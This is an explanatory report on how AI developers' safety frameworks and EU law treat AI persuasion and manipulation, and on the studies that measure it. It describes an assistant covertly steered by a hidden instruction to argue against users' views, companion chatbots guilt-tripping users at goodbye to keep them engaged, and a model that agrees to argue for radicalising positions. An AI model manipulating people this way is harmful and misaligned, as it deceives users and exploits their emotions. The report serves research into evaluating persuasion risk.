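The large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test new models for and what they will do if they find one. Each framework is based on a threat model, which describes who might use a system to cause harm, how, and to whom. The companies disagree about whether the frameworks should cover persuasion, and most of their threat models focus more on chatbots than on emotional videos.

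### How the companies treat persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of its main risk categories until April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" risk on persuasion by then. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk counts as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

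OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit these criteria. A manipulated election could do enormous harm, but that harm is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. The company said it would instead rely on banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigating misuse, and supporting laws about labelling the origin of AI content. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

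OpenAI soon returned to manipulation because of new laws. In May 2026 it announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and EU rules (OpenAI, 2026). There, OpenAI lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI set three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it describes its approach as "exploratory".

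OpenAI also argues that monitoring a model after release may work better against manipulation than testing it beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, since a laboratory test can't identify who will run a network of fake accounts. But monitoring mostly shows OpenAI what people ask its models to produce, and little about whether the output changed anyone's mind. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework, so its approach may change again.

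Google added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches an earlier "alert threshold" gets a closer assessment. In April 2026, Google added lower levels to catch less extreme risks, but it has not yet set one for manipulation.

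Google's threshold covers changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model". A sufficiently powerful chatbot that argues with voters would qualify. Fabricated videos, the form of AI persuasion that people warn about most, appear to fall outside the definition, because someone who watches one on Instagram has not interacted with the model that made it.

Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it thought the ability was too poorly understood. Its usage rules forbid influence operations. In its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic has mostly treated persuasion as a misuse risk, with testers checking whether Claude agrees to help with harmful requests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside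 weapons and cybersecurity risks.

### What EU rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's four categories closely follow them. The code describes persuasion, deception and personalised targeting aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, presumably including a judge choosing a sentence. It emphasises multi-turn conversations in which people can't tell that they are being influenced.

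Article 5 of the AI Act has been binding since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A second clause bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way.

An emotional appeal is therefore not illegal in itself. To act against a charity over an AI-generated picture of a hungry child, a regulator would have to show that the technique was manipulative or deceptive, that it seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, and that significant harm was likely. The regulator would also have to show that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made. Experiments test this with a control group, which a regulator investigating a real campaign will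 rarely have.

### Fear and facts

Google's account gives emotion the largest role. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) defines harmful manipulation as exploiting "emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities" to trick people, and beneficial persuasion as using facts and evidence to help people act in their own interest. She contrasts an AI that gives someone facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a harmful choice.

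The contrast is clear in her example but not in others. Pictures on cigarette packs use fear to encourage people to quit, which most smokers would agree is good for them. In the British chatbot experiments, the prompt that told AI models to lead with facts made them more persuasive and less accurate. A model can mislead a voter with calmly stated false statistics. King's definition can cover this, since it includes cognitive vulnerabilities, but a tester who looks mainly for fear and guilt would miss it. OpenAI, the EU code and Article 5 define the problem by deception, targeting or distorted behaviour, so their definitions depend less on what the audience feels.

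### What the tests measure

King describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers recorded each person's initial attitude, then randomly assigned them to an AI explicitly instructed to manipulate, an AI without such instructions, or a comparison group that did not use AI. They measured attitudes again and gave people a chance to act. In the finance studies, for example, participants made simulated investments, and in the health studies they chose between dietary supplements.

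The AI was least effective on health. Success in one subject did not predict success in another, so a single score for how manipulative a model is could be misleading. The models used manipulative tactics most often when told to, and some tactics seemed more likely to lead to harmful choices, though King says this needs more research. Unlike many persuasion experiments, the studies measured behaviour as well as attitudes. But they did not compare the same facts with and without emotional detail, so they can't show how much vividness contributed. Google plans to study audio, video and images next.

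Some tests measure whether a model is willing to persuade, rather than whether it changes people's minds. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation when asked. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. These results help find weak safeguards, but a model that refuses gets a good score however persuasive its arguments would have been.

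Other studies compare AI with existing campaign methods. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. This comparison is useful to a campaign deciding how to spend its money, but it doesn't isolate the effect of vividness, because an AI and an advertisement differ in much more than style.

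### Tactics that models use unprompted

A model may also use persuasive tactics without being asked to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) looked for such tactics in 6,000 simulated conversations with five models, based on Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used a list of 40 tactics to label every reply, including its own.

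Nearly every reply contained at least one tactic. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of replies, and framing (presenting a subject from a particular angle) appeared in 34.3%. In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% overall, and appeals to positive emotion were also more common.

Only 22.6% of human replies to the same Reddit posts contained logical appeals. People used negative emotion about 10 percentage points more often than the models did, and personal testimony from non-experts about 8 points more often. When told to be persuasive, the models relied even more on logic and framing, and much less on encouraging users to reflect.

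These results suggest that chatbots don't usually tell moving stories. The results don't show that the replies persuaded anyone, and the list of tactics is so broad that most helpful advice would contain at least one. The users were simulated, and the human advice used for comparison came from the most upvoted comments, which may not be typical. The audit also measured what models usually do, which is a poor guide to what a propagandist could get them to do with different instructions.

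| | King | Kowal and colleagues | Poungpeth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Steer choices, such as investments | Argue for harmful positions | Answer everyday questions |
| Medium | Text | Text | Text |
| Audience | Over 10,000 people | No measured human audience | Simulated users |
| Outcome | Attitudes and behaviour | Whether the model tries | Tactics in the replies |
| Delay | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
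| Comparison | A group that did not use AI | Different models | Human replies on Reddit |

### Simulated audiences

Testing persuasion on people is slow and expensive because detecting an effect as small as video's advantage over a transcript takes thousands of participants. Developers who release several models a year may be tempted to use AI models to simulate the participants instead.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested how well this works using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones to the same posts. They then had eight AI models play the person who wrote each post and decide whether the reply had changed their view.

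The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They also agreed with each other much more than with people, so averaging several models' verdicts would not solve the problem.

The largest gap was for replies that relied only on an emotional appeal, which changed people's minds 41.67% of the time, while the models predicted 24.34% on average. A developer who used such models to test a purely emotional message would probably underestimate how persuasive it is.

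This finding is uncertain because only about 60 replies (1.0%) were purely emotional, which gives the human figure a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 54%. The human figure is also below the sample's average success rate, which was set at 50% by design, so the result doesn't show that emotion works especially well on people. When replies combined emotion with logic and credibility, the models overestimated their success rate, predicting 65.93% when the real figure was 57.08%. We therefore can't correct a simulated result by adding a fixed amount for every message that contains emotion.

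All eight models also became more resistant to persuasion when the researchers asked them to predict another person's reaction instead of playing that person. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrongly accepted an unsuccessful reply in 37.6% of all its judgments when playing the person, but in only 8.6% when predicting the reaction. A company could therefore make the same message look more or less persuasive by rewording the instructions.

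A simulated audience lacks other human traits that vividness might act on. It doesn't scroll past dull posts, and unless someone programs it to, it won't forget a statistic overnight while still remembering a vivid detail such as stale sushi. It also has no money of its own to donate.

### Choices that inflate or hide the effect of vividness

The design of a test can make vivid content look stronger or weaker than it is, even with a real audience.

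| Design choice | Likely error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people how persuasive a message is | Too high | Ratings exceed measured effects |
| No plain version | Too high | Vividness gets credit for the information |
| Everyone must watch or read | Too low for vividness, too high for total impact | Removes competition for attention |
| Text only | Too low | Leaves out faces, voices and pictures |
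| Attitudes only | Could go either way | Actions follow a different pattern |
| No delay | Could go either way | Effects fade, but stories may last longer |

Forced attention causes the two errors in the third row, which are easy to confuse. It hides any advantage vivid content has in attracting viewers, and it makes both versions seem more influential than they would be in a feed where most people ignore them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes under this kind of forced exposure.

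Several of these errors can occur in the same test. In a typical chatbot test, researchers pay people to read text, ask for their opinion immediately, and don't include a plain version of the emotional argument for comparison. These errors bias the results in different directions and may not cancel out.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla measured how much a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on people being made to pay attention. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they built a general-purpose AI assistant and recruited 3,160 people in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, the assistant began following a hidden instruction to argue against some users' opinions of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.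 It did this for eight weeks, and the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval about 0 to 0.069). At the end of the study, some people who had used the normal assistant had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view. This moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, about ten times as far. The researchers estimate that the open conversation would have shifted a vote on the policy by 21 percentage points, and the covert campaign by 1 point.

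One reason was that many people never encountered the argument. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned. After five weeks, when only a third of the group had seen a mention, the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to the assistant's home page. Without these additions, the share who never saw one would probably have been higher.

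The second reason was that the argument had little effect on the people who encountered it. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD per person reached, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Limited reach therefore explains roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and the weaker effect explains the remaining factor of five. The assistant's remarks about basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, versus 212 in the open argument.

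Fading may explain some of the second factor, because people rated their views right after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a covert one. Among people who had an opening to discuss the policy within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect was about 0.14 SD per person reached. These people were not a random group, so this is only weak evidence of fading.

People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think that the assistant was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD), and less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD). A company that made its chatbot argue more forcefully might persuade more people but would also be easier to catch.

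The study covers only one cautious instruction and one fairly obscure policy, so it doesn't set an upper limit on covert persuasion. It also didn't compare emotional remarks with factual ones. A moving story about a laid-off neighbour might work better than a passing fact, but it would seem more out of place in a conversation about a spreadsheet.

### Reach, effect and persistence

Velez and colleagues conclude that future evaluations should measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. They cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%.

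Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Adding a term for fading gives a simple estimate:

Impact = people reached × effect per person × share of the effect that persists

In an example with invented numbers, a campaign releases an emotional AI video that two million people watch and offers a chatbot that 20,000 people agree to talk to. The effect is the rise in the share of people who support the campaign's position.

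| | People reached | Effect per person | Share left on polling day | Extra supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 2,000,000 | 1 pp | 20% | 4,000 |
| AI conversation | 20,000 | 10 pp | 40% | 800 |

The video gains five times as many supporters as the chatbot, even though a conversation is ten times as persuasive per person and its effect lasts twice as long. The chatbot would need 100,000 conversations to match the video. A test that measured only the effect per person would wrongly rank the chatbot above the video.

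The same calculation can isolate the effect of vividness. Suppose a plain version of the video would have reached one million people and moved them by 0.5 points, with the same share persisting. It would have gained 1,000 supporters, so vividness accounts for 3,000 of the 4,000. An experiment that made everyone watch would measure only the half-point difference between the versions. Applying that difference to an audience of two million would attribute only 2,000 extra supporters to vividness, because it doesn't account for the viewers who would have ignored the plain version.

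The formula simplifies real campaigns, in which opponents release their own videos and many viewers already agree with what they see. Its three numbers also depend on each other, since the people most willing to discuss politics with a chatbot may have the firmest views. An average is also of little use for assessing a threat aimed at one official. But the formula helps identify which numbers are missing. Researchers often have a rough count of how many people a viral AI image reached but no estimate of its effect. For chatbots, they have good estimates of the effect but very little information about reach.

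Cost affects how many people a campaign can reach. Simon cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and their colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of getting people to take part, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. On this estimate, AI saves money, but much less than the low price of generating text might suggest.

### Emotional pressure from companion chatbots

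A companion chatbot, which people use for friendship or romance, can apply emotional pressure without showing a vivid image. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined 1,200 user farewells on six popular companion apps. The chatbots responded to roughly four out of ten with an emotionally manipulative message. Some chatbots made users feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they would miss. Others ignored the goodbye or wrote as though they were physically holding the user back.

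In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement with the chatbot after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made them more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that counted only the extra messages would miss part of the effect on its business.

This threat differs from an emotional video in several ways. The pressure comes from the user's relationship with the chatbot, and a short, plain sentence can be enough. The chatbot isn't trying to change the user's opinion of a policy, so a test of political attitudes would not detect the pressure. A companion chatbot can also repeat the tactic at every goodbye, whereas someone may see a video only once, and the user may be lonely or very young.

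The companies' frameworks also don't clearly cover this tactic. Making users feel guilty for saying goodbye exploits an emotional vulnerability, as in King's definition, but ten more minutes of chatting is far from the severe harm that Google's threshold requires. Article 5 might apply if an app exploited a child's age and caused significant harm, which could build up over months of use. Most persuasion tests end after one conversation whose length the researchers control. To detect this kind of pressure, researchers would have to let people leave when they wanted and record how long they stayed.
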